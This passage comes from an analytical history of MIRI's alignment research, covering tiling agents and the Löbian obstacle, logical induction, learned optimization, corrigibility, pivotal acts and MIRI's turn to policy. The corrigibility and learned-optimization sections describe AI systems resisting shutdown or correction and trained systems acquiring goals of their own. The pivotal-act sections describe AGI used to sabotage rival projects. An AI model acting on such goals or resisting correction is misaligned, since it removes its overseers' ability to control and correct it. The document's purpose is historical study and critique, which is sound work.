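2. If T proves L, then it also proves □L → P, which is the same thing. It can also prove □L, because it can check its own proof of L. Together these give a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
3. Now suppose that T also proves □P → P. Combined with step 2, this gives □L → P.
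4. But □L → P is just L, so T has proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L.
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give P.

The derivation works for any P, including "0 = 1". A system that trusted all its own proofs would therefore prove that 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove anything, including that every action is safe. So no consistent system of this strength can trust all its own proofs.

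The obvious solution, giving the child a weaker system, works for only a limited number of generations. Let T+1 be T with the added assumption that T's proofs are right. A parent using T+1 can safely approve a child that uses T, but that child can only approve a grandchild with a still weaker system. A parent that starts at T+100 can therefore count on only a hundred generations. Starting with infinitely many such assumptions does not help, because the sequence of weaker systems still ends after finitely many steps.

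Weaker systems are also worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove for each height of monster that every strategy eventually wins, but it cannot prove the single statement that this holds for all heights. A system that also assumes whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true can prove that statement. An AI that insisted on proof would lose mathematical ability each time it rewrote itself to improve.

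### Partial fixes

One early idea was an infinite series of systems in which each trusts the next but not itself. It fails because the first system can show that its own proofs also work in the second, and so it trusts itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the idea by adding a condition. System n trusts the next one only if the number n does not encode a proof that set theory contradicts itself. Each system can check this for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers, which blocks the step that made the original idea fail. Every system in the series can then approve the next, and none is weaker than T. However, the first system comes to believe that set theory is contradictory, which is an odd belief for a trustworthy AI.

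Benya Fallenstein's approach, which took shape at MIRI's April 2013 workshop, adds an unknown number k to the system. As long as k is above zero, the parent can accept whatever the child proves, with k reduced by one. People outside the system can see that k may be arbitrarily large, but the agent cannot see this. The walkthrough presents the approach as a technical victory but says it is unclear what k would mean to a real agent.

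*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) described a class of well-behaved environments in which some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considered avoiding the problem by limiting the second agent to proving theorems, so that it never acts on its own, or by forbidding an AI to rewrite certain parts of its code.

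Progress after that was slow. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, notes that the results still covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best one. It also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent that trusts its future self without reason may put off a task forever because it can always do it later. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original problem while working on something else. According to MIRI's *2018 in review*, the paper describing it was still forthcoming in May 2019.

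Giving up certainty turned out to be more promising. In 2013, the year the tiling paper came out, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to an agent that reasons in probabilities, but he did not show that such an agent would approve its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, which means choosing the action whose possible outcomes are best on average.

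### When would the obstacle matter?

The obstacle only affects an AI that rewrites itself or builds its own successors, and that requires proof that the result is safe. People around MIRI defended that standard by arguing that a self-improving AI might change itself a billion times. If one change in a million went wrong, that would make a thousand errors, any of which might alter its goals. In their view, ordinary reasoning is too unreliable for this, but formal proof might be reliable enough.

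However, companies went on to build large neural networks whose abilities come from training on data. Engineers rely largely on tests to decide whether to train and release a successor, and the old network never has to prove anything about the new one. Researchers studying self-improvement in language models can also accept a weaker standard than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the Löbian obstacle among the formal limits on self-improvement, then requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Löb's theorem still rules out the design that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied, but the leading companies never adopted it.

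A defender of MIRI could reply that it called tiling a toy problem, never said that the first AGI would reason this way, and was trying to understand what it means for one mind to trust a more capable one. This is fair, but that goal makes the research hard to judge, because almost any theorem can make the person who proves it less confused.

### Logical induction, embedded agency and corrigibility

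MIRI was proudest of logical induction, which it published in September 2016. Under standard probability theory, anyone who is certain of some axioms is also certain of everything that follows from them. But a mathematician may reasonably give a conjecture a 90 percent chance of being true years before anyone proves it. Garrabrant and several colleagues found an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements well before it can prove or disprove them. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and no reasonably fast betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

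The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Soares wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction" and were not supposed to. He was excited because nobody could have written down such a theory a few years earlier. Most of its early uses came from within MIRI's own circle. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, adapted its methods to predict ordinary sequences of data, and Sam Eisenstat used it to solve a version of the tiling problem for agents that are uncertain about logic.

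*Embedded Agency*, which first appeared in 2018, describes problems more than it reports results. Textbook theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game. A real AI is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has to reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant traced four groups of problems to this fact: how such an agent makes decisions, how it models a world that contains it, how it can trust a successor (which includes the Löbian obstacle), and how to keep its parts from working towards different goals.

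The last group led to what was probably the agenda's most widely used work, "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019). In it, Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three collaborators from outside MIRI asked what happens when a training process selects a system for good performance and the system has a goal of its own. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for having children, yet many people use birth control. Unlike the Löbian obstacle, this question applies directly to neural networks. MIRI (2019) reported that by the end of the year people across the field were responding to the paper.

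MIRI also helped define corrigibility early on. A corrigible AI lets its makers correct it or switch it off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Others soon worked on closely related questions. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong published "Safely interruptible agents", which MIRI partly supported. The same year, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed that an AI should be unsure what people want and learn it from them, which gives it a reason to accept correction. In a 2017 reply that MIRI counted among its own work, Ryan Carey argued that this reason can disappear if the programmers have made mistakes elsewhere in the system.

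MIRI's shortest-lived agenda was the one closest to what companies were building. In 2016 MIRI started "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems", a list of problems for AI systems that resemble present-day machine learning, such as how to stop them from causing large side effects. MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on this agenda, but the plan lasted little more than a year. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) called the agenda "less obviously tractable" than its other work, and the researchers working on it had left for other projects.

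### The turn to engineering

By then Soares and Yudkowsky had a different approach in mind, and in early 2017 MIRI began a second programme, which grew out of work Fallenstein had started around 2015. Companies train neural networks by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting millions of internal numbers so that the network does slightly better. The resulting network may work well even though nobody can say how. MIRI wanted to find another foundation for optimization that people could understand and align from the beginning. It also hoped to build transparent parts of cognition and to experiment on alignment problems that nobody had yet put into software.

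The new programme also changed whom MIRI could hire. Work on agent foundations needed unusual mathematicians with very particular taste in problems, and MIRI had found few of them. Good software engineers were much easier to find, and Soares believed that their work could now advance MIRI's research. The engineers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that mathematicians tend to like.

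At the end of 2017, MIRI set a target of hiring about ten research staff over two years, most of them engineers. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, up from an estimated $1.9 million in 2017. A year earlier, it had planned to grow slowly and stop at 13 to 17 technical researchers.

Donors soon gave MIRI far more than it had planned for. It raised over $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, and about 42 percent came in cryptocurrency during a boom in prices. Open Philanthropy also increased its support. MIRI spent much of the extra money on recruitment. In 2018 it ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops that introduced computer scientists to AI risk, and it hosted nine interns. It also raised salaries that were well below market rates and paid about $300,000 to secure and renovate a larger office. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris,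 I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his job as a mix of teaching at these workshops, interviewing engineers and doing some of the undisclosed research.

Hiring started slowly. By late November 2018, MIRI had added two of the ten researchers it wanted, and it called the target "doable (though ambitious)" (MIRI, 2018). In May 2019 it expected to reach six to eight by the end of the year. By December 2019 it had eight, with a ninth due to start in February.

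| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| New research staff, 2018–2019 | About 10 | 8, and a ninth due in February 2020 |
| Spending in 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.75 million |
| Spending in 2019 | $3.5 million | About $6 million |
| Spending in 2020 | $6.8 million (estimate from December 2019) | $7.7 million |

MIRI came close to its hiring target but spent about 70 percent more in 2019 than it first expected. Relocating staff during the COVID-19 pandemic caused much of its 2020 overrun. None of this suggests that the programme failed for lack of money or people.

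### Results that stayed inside MIRI

MIRI had been publishing less of its work since early 2017. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would generally keep new results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because a release would help safety in a specific way.

Part of the reason was MIRI's old worry that published safety research could help others build more powerful AI, a risk that is hard to judge in advance. Soares thought it would be harmless to publish something like interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors in a calculation and makes computers more reliable but no faster. He contrasted this with probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to inventing the systems that can. If MIRI's work was more like probability theory, publishing it might bring AGI closer.

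Soares said that the worry also made MIRI researchers, himself included, flinch away from ideas that might be dangerous, and that they reported thinking more freely at retreats where they had agreed to share nothing. He added that explaining half-formed ideas took a lot of time and did outsiders little good. Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, for example, were of little use to most people until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

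Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money, and it would get less criticism from other scientists. He does not seem to have worried much that donors and other researchers would have no evidence of progress except the impressions of the people doing the work. In late 2018 he wrote that none of them expected the research "to die soon". In December 2019 he was disappointed with the results so far, but he felt less confused every week and expected exciting results reasonably soon.

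The published work showed some warning signs, though MIRI cautioned that it was not representative. Garrabrant scored each year's public progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Work on how an agent models the world scored 5 in 2015 and 2016, 2 in 2017, and 1 in 2018. In 2018, three of his five categories fell short of his predictions and none exceeded them. The scores partly reflect secrecy, because MIRI had kept more of its work private than Garrabrant expected when he made the predictions.

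### "Largely failed"

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project to find new foundations for AI had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly for how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began looking for something new. MIRI abandoned its year-old plan to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

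Because of the non-disclosure rule, nobody outside MIRI could help decide between those three explanations. Other researchers who want to replace gradient descent with something easier to understand can learn that an able team gave up after almost four years, but not which approaches it tried or where they failed. This is a considerable loss, because the details of a failed attempt are often its most useful result.

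In Mintzberg and Waters's terms, both research programmes were realized and largely deliberate. MIRI announced in April 2013 that it would do mathematics, and did so for more than a decade. In 2017 it announced that it would hire engineers and experiment with new foundations, and it did. The choice of individual topics was less deliberate, because MIRI's management was loose and its mathematicians mostly followed their own taste in problems. The mathematical work therefore looks like a process strategy. The machine learning agenda of 2016 went mostly unrealized.

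Neither programme reached its goal. MIRI never produced a theory that would let an AGI developer build an aligned system, and MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". By then it had turned to policy and public communication. The programmes' failure is evidence that the problem is hard or that MIRI's approach to it was poor. It is much weaker evidence about whether developers would have used a good theory, since MIRI never had one to offer them.

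### Who uses the work now

The agent foundations work continued after the 2020 decision. That year Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Kosoy worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. But MIRI scaled back its alignment research from late 2020, and the agent foundations team appears to have left during 2024. By that December MIRI was building up its communications and technical governance teams, and said only that it still supported some alignment research.

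The remaining tiling research is small and scattered. Demski has continued it with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport. *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for people to join a tiling project, mentions many unpublished results and ideas, but says this research has a long way to go before it gives "non-obvious" advice. The appeal's author wanted to train newcomers until they could make progress.

A MIRI employee, speaking personally, later called the agent foundations team a clear success whose ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency in AI. Some theoretical work supports this. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and argues that the logics behind most formal models of agents in computer science, game theory and philosophy become inconsistent once the agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid this problem. *Self-Reference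 in Large Language Models* shows that the problem still comes up in work on self-improving AI in 2026.

But both papers use MIRI's work to warn about what an agent cannot do, rather than to make a working system safe, which was the purpose of the research. The claim that the work was "foundational" holds up better for corrigibility and for the idea that a trained system may acquire goals of its own, because both apply to neural networks and researchers outside MIRI worked on them early. The word seems too strong for tiling and logical induction, which have mostly interested specialists.

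## What was a "pivotal act", and what became of the idea?

MIRI's mathematicians hoped to help whoever built the first AGI, but their work didn't cover what the builders should use the AGI for. By 2017 MIRI thought the builders should use it for a pivotal act, a single large intervention that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. MIRI thought decisions about the long-run future could wait until that danger was over.

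A pivotal act makes "a large positive difference a billion years later", according to *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, the online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky published much of his thinking about alignment. Researchers at first also called catastrophes "pivotal", but by late 2021 they used the word only for good events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or make a good outcome far more likely.

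One of the page's examples is an AI that can scan human brains and run them as software. Its operators copy fifty researchers and run the copies 10,000 times faster than living brains, so each copy gets about 27 years of thinking time a day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be short of time. Other candidates include making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, at least for a while and without too much collateral damage.

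The best-known example is melting every GPU, the type of chip companies use to train AI. Issa Rice's wiki entry *Pivotal act* traces it to a discussion between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo about an AGI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to melt the GPUs. This example was only a stand-in, and in the comments under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai recalled that Yudkowsky had a different act in mind and kept it secret.

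Many good achievements, such as curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market or proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), are not pivotal acts because they would not reduce the danger from AGI. When Taylor suggested to colleagues at MIRI that they could use AI to make billions of dollars, they answered that a pivotal act had to be much bigger.

Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow because almost any project can look relevant to AI safety if the chain of reasoning is long enough. For example, a researcher seeking an AI safety grant may prefer to write about driverless trucks and unemployment, because that paper is sure to get finished. The researcher could then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race for AI. Arbital illustrates the definition with a deck that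 contains a few aces, dealt until an ace appears. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. Changing the aces from 10 to 90 percent red would be pivotal, while raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very desirable but not pivotal.

### From running the future to doing one job

MIRI's earlier plan called for a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own judgement to shape the long-term future, in this case by following coherent extrapolated volition. A task-directed AGI, which Bostrom called a genie, instead carries out limited jobs that people give it. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why this type might be easier to make safe, perhaps reducing the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The AI can ask its users what they mean, it needs only enough power for the job, and the job comes to an end. Its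 makers also have to describe only the job and not everything people value.

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of asking an AI to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI should not paint everything else pink to make sure it misses no car, use white paint under pink light because it is cheaper, or run over people in its way. If the users press an abort button, any nanomachines it has released must also stop. Telling the AI to change as little as possible is not enough, because it might then alter people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

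The example also shows why a task might not be easier to specify than a sovereign's goal. "Paint the cars without bad side effects" is a short request, but an AI would need to know much of what people value to tell which side effects are bad. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could learn to avoid large effects of any kind, or to check them with its users first, without learning which ones are bad.

Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, doubted that this made AI much safer. In an exchange on Arbital, he asked Yudkowsky to imagine an AI that usually predicts what its user would say and only occasionally asks. Christiano argued that its mistakes would mostly be harmless, since even a crude model of a person would not predict an order to kill that person. He also argued that an AI that had to consult people about every longer-term decision would soon be impractical. Yudkowsky replied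 that a powerful AI might find a proposal that would kill its user but that the user would approve by mistake, in which case the AI would have predicted the approval correctly. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign was a lot harder to build than a cautious task-directed AI.

MIRI gradually turned to task-directed AGI between about 2014 and 2017. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* says that in 2014 MIRI proposed research on AI that accepts correction. Yudkowsky created the Arbital page on task-directed AGI in June 2015. In March 2016 he wrote that MIRI and related organizations had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring technical work on the subject, which fits Tyre's recollection of a switch around 2016. MIRI made the idea part of its official strategic picture in December 2017.

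MIRI did not explain the change at the time. People there later argued that nobody could get coherent extrapolated volition working within a few years of the first AGI, by which time someone else might have destroyed the world. They also thought that getting a sovereign's goal almost right could be much worse than getting a limited task almost right.

The new plan had a political drawback, which Arbital calls an "ongoing moral hazard". A sovereign's makers have unusual power mainly while building it, but the users of a task-directed AGI have it for as long as they use the system.

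### The 2017 scenario

In its 2017 fundraising post, MIRI worked backward from a good long-run outcome in a chain of eight steps, repeatedly asking what would most likely have to come before.

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about. MIRI thought that people knew very little about this, and that anyone who hurried to lock in one vision would make catastrophic mistakes.
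2. To avoid that hurry, humanity needs a stable period in which to gather knowledge and improve its judgement. It might also use the time to solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI.
3. Before the stable period can begin, the acute risk period has to end. This was MIRI's term for the time during which newly possible AGI could cause extinction.
4. Somebody ends the acute risk period with a technology that removes the immediate danger. MIRI thought that several future technologies might do this, but did not name them.
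5. The likeliest way to get such a technology soon enough is to have task-directed AGI automate a fairly small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering.
6. Somebody therefore has to build a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities that these jobs require. MIRI expected every further capability to make alignment harder.
7. The project that builds it needs a technological lead and has to be "operationally adequate". Its developers also need to know which problem each part of the system is solving, and they may change the system only in ways that preserve this knowledge.
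8. Such knowledge is possible only if leading researchers steer early towards "alignment-conducive" designs, meaning kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that fixing most other designs afterwards would take several years.

Steps 3 to 6 describe the pivotal act, although MIRI did not use the term in the list. Rice later asked whether minimal aligned AGI was the same as task-directed AGI or a separate stage before it. The wording of steps 5 and 6 suggests that both terms referred to the same system.

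MIRI had seven criteria for an operationally adequate project. The project would need strong operational security, so that nobody could steal its work, and "research closure", which means keeping dangerous results inside. It would also need trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, enough resources, a heavy emphasis on alignment, and a security mindset. Someone with a security mindset looks for the hidden assumptions a system's safety depends on, rather than only blocking the attacks that come to mind.

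*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a follow-up by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, and the discussion beneath it explain the vaguer criteria. Trustworthy command means that everyone in charge understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical managers cannot stop the technical leaders from deleting the code or ending the project. Commitment to the common good covers people alive now and the far future, and includes enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounds good.

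The lead had to be long enough for the project to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. MIRI wrote in 2017 that no existing project met all the conditions, though it saw ways for some to meet them. It promised to say more about the conditions, but its staff repeatedly failed to find wording they were comfortable publishing. In June 2022, MIRI released Yudkowsky's 2017 draft on the subject, nearly unedited. For more than four years, then, developers who wanted to meet the standard had little to work from except a list of phrases.

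### A forecast or a plan?

At least two readers mistook the eight steps for MIRI's own plan. Bensinger explained in the follow-up post that the list described what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world, conditional on good outcomes". MIRI was working on the eighth step and was "not trying to develop AGI". Other readers had misread "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was telling developers to cut corners. Bensinger said that developers should keep the system's capabilities to a minimum, and also engineer it so thoroughly that it would fail safely even if it turned out much smarter than intended.

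A conditional forecast is much weaker than a plan. If a penniless person is a millionaire next year, the most likely explanation may be a lottery win, but that does not mean the person plans to rely on winning the lottery. A series of steps can also be the best option available and still be unlikely to work. If six steps each had an independent 70 percent chance of success, all six would succeed only about 12 percent of the time.

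Most of the scenario was therefore about what an unnamed AGI project might do. MIRI itself intended only to work out which designs would be easier to align and to share what it learned with developers. It did much of that research but kept most of the results to itself, and the leading companies built large, opaque neural networks anyway. MIRI thought no adequate project existed to carry out the pivotal act.

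The correction is a plain public denial, and Taylor's uncertain recollections of conversations at MIRI are too weak to overturn it. The denial does not prove that nobody at MIRI hoped to take part, however. MIRI's bylaws still allowed it to build an AI "as necessary", and its research was about to become confidential.

But besides predicting the scenario, MIRI chose its research by reasoning backward from it and told developers what an adequate project would look like. For a reader at an AI company, there was little difference between "this is how things would probably go well" and "somebody should do this".

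### Critch on the intention itself

Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a team's plan to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force does damage long before anybody carries it out. The team might hack its competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flood the public with propaganda until governments close them, or threaten to do these things.

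Such a project needs staff who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch predicted that these people would trust outsiders too little to cooperate with them. As the team grew, they would also begin to suspect colleagues whose opinions sounded like those of outsiders, and would keep secrets from them too. If the team ever got a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Employees would also change jobs, and rivals would hear about the plan. Fearing for their property and even their physical safety, those rivals would race harder and take more risks.

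Critch also found a gap in the usual justification for such acts. He accepted that AGI could cause extinction, and that some project would eventually build unsafe AGI if the world let every project continue. But it doesn't follow that the first team to succeed has to stop the others itself. A company will probably develop other alarming capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them and who can then help bring in regulation. Critch was even willing for humanity to develop tools for destroying the hardware of a runaway AI, as long as AGI companies were not the ones planning to build them.

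*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, a forum post, formalizes the point about racing as a game in which two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing brings a probability *p* of a catastrophe, which gives both a payoff of −1. A developer gets *u*₁ if it builds the first friendly AI and *u*₂ if the other one does. If neither races, both get 0. In the simplest version, the winner immediately controls all other AI development, so the world runs the risk only once.

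Suppose that *p* is 0.3, *u*₁ is 0.5 and *u*₂ is −0.5. A developer that races alone can expect 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05, slightly above zero. If its rival is already racing, staying out gives it 0.7 × (−0.5) − 0.3 = −0.65, while joining gives it an even chance of winning and an expected −0.3. So each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The result depends on the numbers, particularly on how much each developer dislikes the other's victory. The pivotal act also contributes, because a winner who could not stop the loser would leave the world facing a second risky project.

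Critch's prediction is plausible, but it does not explain the race that took place. He wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to support pivotal acts, yet commercial and national rivalry has apparently been enough to make them race.

### One act or a process?

In June 2022 Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He argued that humanity may still need to change course sharply, but that many institutions could each carry out part of the change. He imagined an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if different companies and states designed the devices, approved them and installed them in their own territory. Critch argued that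 attempting this coordination would be safer and more practical than pursuing a pivotal act, though he did not claim that humanity would manage it.

Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the monitors would remain friendly to their citizens. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how scary such acts are. He had also argued that no weak pivotal act exists, because anything powerful enough to prevent every other AGI is too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe.

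Another reply distinguished two meanings of "safer". When American regulators delayed COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the chance that a bad test would hurt someone, but people suffered more harm from having no tests. Similarly, a careful AGI project that adds partners and procedures may become less likely to cause a disaster itself but more likely to lose to a careless project. The writer was willing to accept a process if it turned out to be the best option, but did not want people to rule out single acts before studying them.

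These replies show that Critch's example was unfinished, as he had admitted. They do little to answer his point about intentions, since a company that plans a pivotal act frightens its rivals whether or not a better plan exists. Dai has since raised a more practical difficulty with the standard example, in which an AI burns all the GPUs: everyone would start building new ones the next day. Such an act would have to continue as a system of enforcement, which would face most of the questions Yudkowsky put to Critch.

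Other critics objected to the concept itself. In the comments under *Pivotal acts means something specific*, one argued that the term divides possible actions artificially and encourages heroics, which is mostly not how people make complex systems safer. A similar comment under Critch's second post pointed out that the definition excludes a programme with an 80 percent chance of getting another fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. It also excludes many small changes that together shift the whole situation. If AI improves gradually, such changes may have time to add up, and no single act would be necessary.

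The dispute stems from different beliefs about how suddenly AI will advance and how likely disaster is. People who expect a sudden jump in capability think that one project will briefly hold a decisive advantage and must use it well. Those who expect continuous progress think that many developers will have similar systems, so no one will be able to dictate the outcome. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain also has little to lose from a drastic gamble, unlike someone who thinks humanity will probably avoid disaster without one.

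So far the evidence favours continuous progress. Companies have released one somewhat better model after another, several competitors have stayed close together, and none has gained the lead that the 2017 scenario required. This makes a successful pivotal act by a single project less likely. Small improvements may still not be enough, because capabilities can outpace safety work even if they grow steadily. Past experience with complex systems may also be a poor guide to machines more intelligent than the people trying to control them.

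### Which later plans absorbed the idea?

Three later plans resemble parts of the 2017 scenario. MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, companies want AI systems to do alignment research, and some writers want democracies to keep a lead in AI.

MIRI's campaign meets the test for absorption. In the comments on Dai's post, Habryka described MIRI as still working on "a pivotal act in the form of an international AI ban", possibly followed by a programme to enhance human intelligence (*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*). The same organization is still trying to remove the immediate danger so that people have time to think. Enhancing human intelligence was already on Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts.

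The campaign for a halt adopted the aim of the pivotal act, but its means are very different. Taylor replied to Habryka that MIRI used to think a pivotal act required an aligned AGI, and that people there had rejected suggestions involving weaker nanotechnology. Arbital classes even a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of a pivotal act. In the 2017 scenario, somebody aligns an AGI and then uses it to end the danger, whereas a halt has to come before anyone builds one. A halt also depends on the consent of many governments, which makes it look more like Critch's pivotal process than like one team melting the world's chips. Yudkowsky's questions about monitoring, and about countries that refuse, now apply to MIRI's own proposal.

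Some of the thinking behind the task-directed AGI survives at MIRI as a fallback. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the MIRI researcher Max Harms proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, so that it obeys the people in charge, tries to limit its impact and reports anything that might be going wrong. Harms considers this very risky and offers it only in case companies go ahead anyway.

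The companies' plans are a weaker case. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and other companies have since pursued similar ideas. Like the minimal aligned AGI, such a system does a limited kind of scientific work and leaves the hardest alignment problems for later. Rice's wiki entry lists faster-than-human progress on the full alignment problem as a pivotal act, and this was also the job of Yudkowsky's fifty copied researchers.

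But the copied researchers in MIRI's scenario would have gained decades or centuries on everyone else. A company's automated researchers work at the same time as its competitors' do, and many of them also speed up AI development. Better alignment research does not stop a careless rival, so by itself it does not end the acute risk period. The companies also use trained neural networks that they only partly understand, which the seventh step of MIRI's scenario ruled out. Their methods owe more to Christiano, who wanted an AI to learn from people's judgements what they would approve, than to Yudkowsky's side of the exchange. Despite the resemblance, there is no good evidence that the companies took the idea from MIRI's scenario.

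Proposals for a democratic lead match only one phrase in the scenario, the "technological edge". Their best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military and economic advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). He also wanted much tighter security at AI companies, and argued that a comfortable lead would let the leader slow down for safety work if necessary, which was also why MIRI had wanted a lead.

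The two leads differ in who holds them and what they are for. MIRI wanted one careful project, with leaders who could delete its code, to be ahead and use its advantage to end the danger for everyone. Aschenbrenner argues that a group of countries has to stay ahead of its authoritarian rivals, and a company can contribute to that lead without meeting most of MIRI's seven criteria. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the whole approach, arguing that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits at much lower risk. People also wanted to stay ahead of hostile powers in dangerous technologies long before MIRI existed, so Aschenbrenner did not need to get the idea from MIRI. Without a credited idea or a transfer of people, this does not count as absorption.

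## Why did MIRI turn from research to campaigning for a halt?

In December 2020, Soares wrote that MIRI's engineering programme had largely failed. MIRI had no plan to replace it and spent the next two years looking for one. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it continued some of its older research on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers, wrote up many of its background views, and helped set up a shared workspace for other AI safety groups. None of this made its leaders more hopeful, and late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone."

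The best-known piece from this period is the "Death with Dignity" post of April 1, 2022, in which Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky's later book, opens with this line. Because he thought survival so unlikely, Yudkowsky proposed that people aim to die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale, doubling the odds from one in a thousand to two in a thousand is worth as much as doubling them from one in ten to two in ten. People could therefore do worthwhile work without convincing themselves that it would succeed, and they had no excuse for desperate or unethical gambles. This gave individuals a reason to keep working, but the post didn't set out a particular course of action for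 MIRI.

### The argument for pessimism

Two months later Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives more than forty reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) puts MIRI's case more simply. It argues that AI will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, AI took about a year to get from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A superintelligent system will very probably pursue goals, and present methods will very probably give it the wrong ones. Such a system would be lethal because it could outmatch people at everything, including science and war. "AGI Ruin" adds that engineers normally learn from failures, but that nobody would survive the first failure with a system this powerful.

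Critics dispute most of these steps. Three founders of the AI company Mechanize attacked the argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The step about wrong goals is probably the most important. Companies train their systems on human writing, so the systems might pick up human values along with knowledge. MIRI replies that understanding what people value doesn't make a system care about it.

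Someone could accept the whole argument and still not conclude that MIRI should campaign for a halt. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky argued that restraint by the leading developers would not be enough, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until weaker groups could build AGI too, unless progress in both stopped worldwide. This was one of his reasons for despair, but less than a year later he was asking governments for something close to such a stop.

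### The public response of 2023

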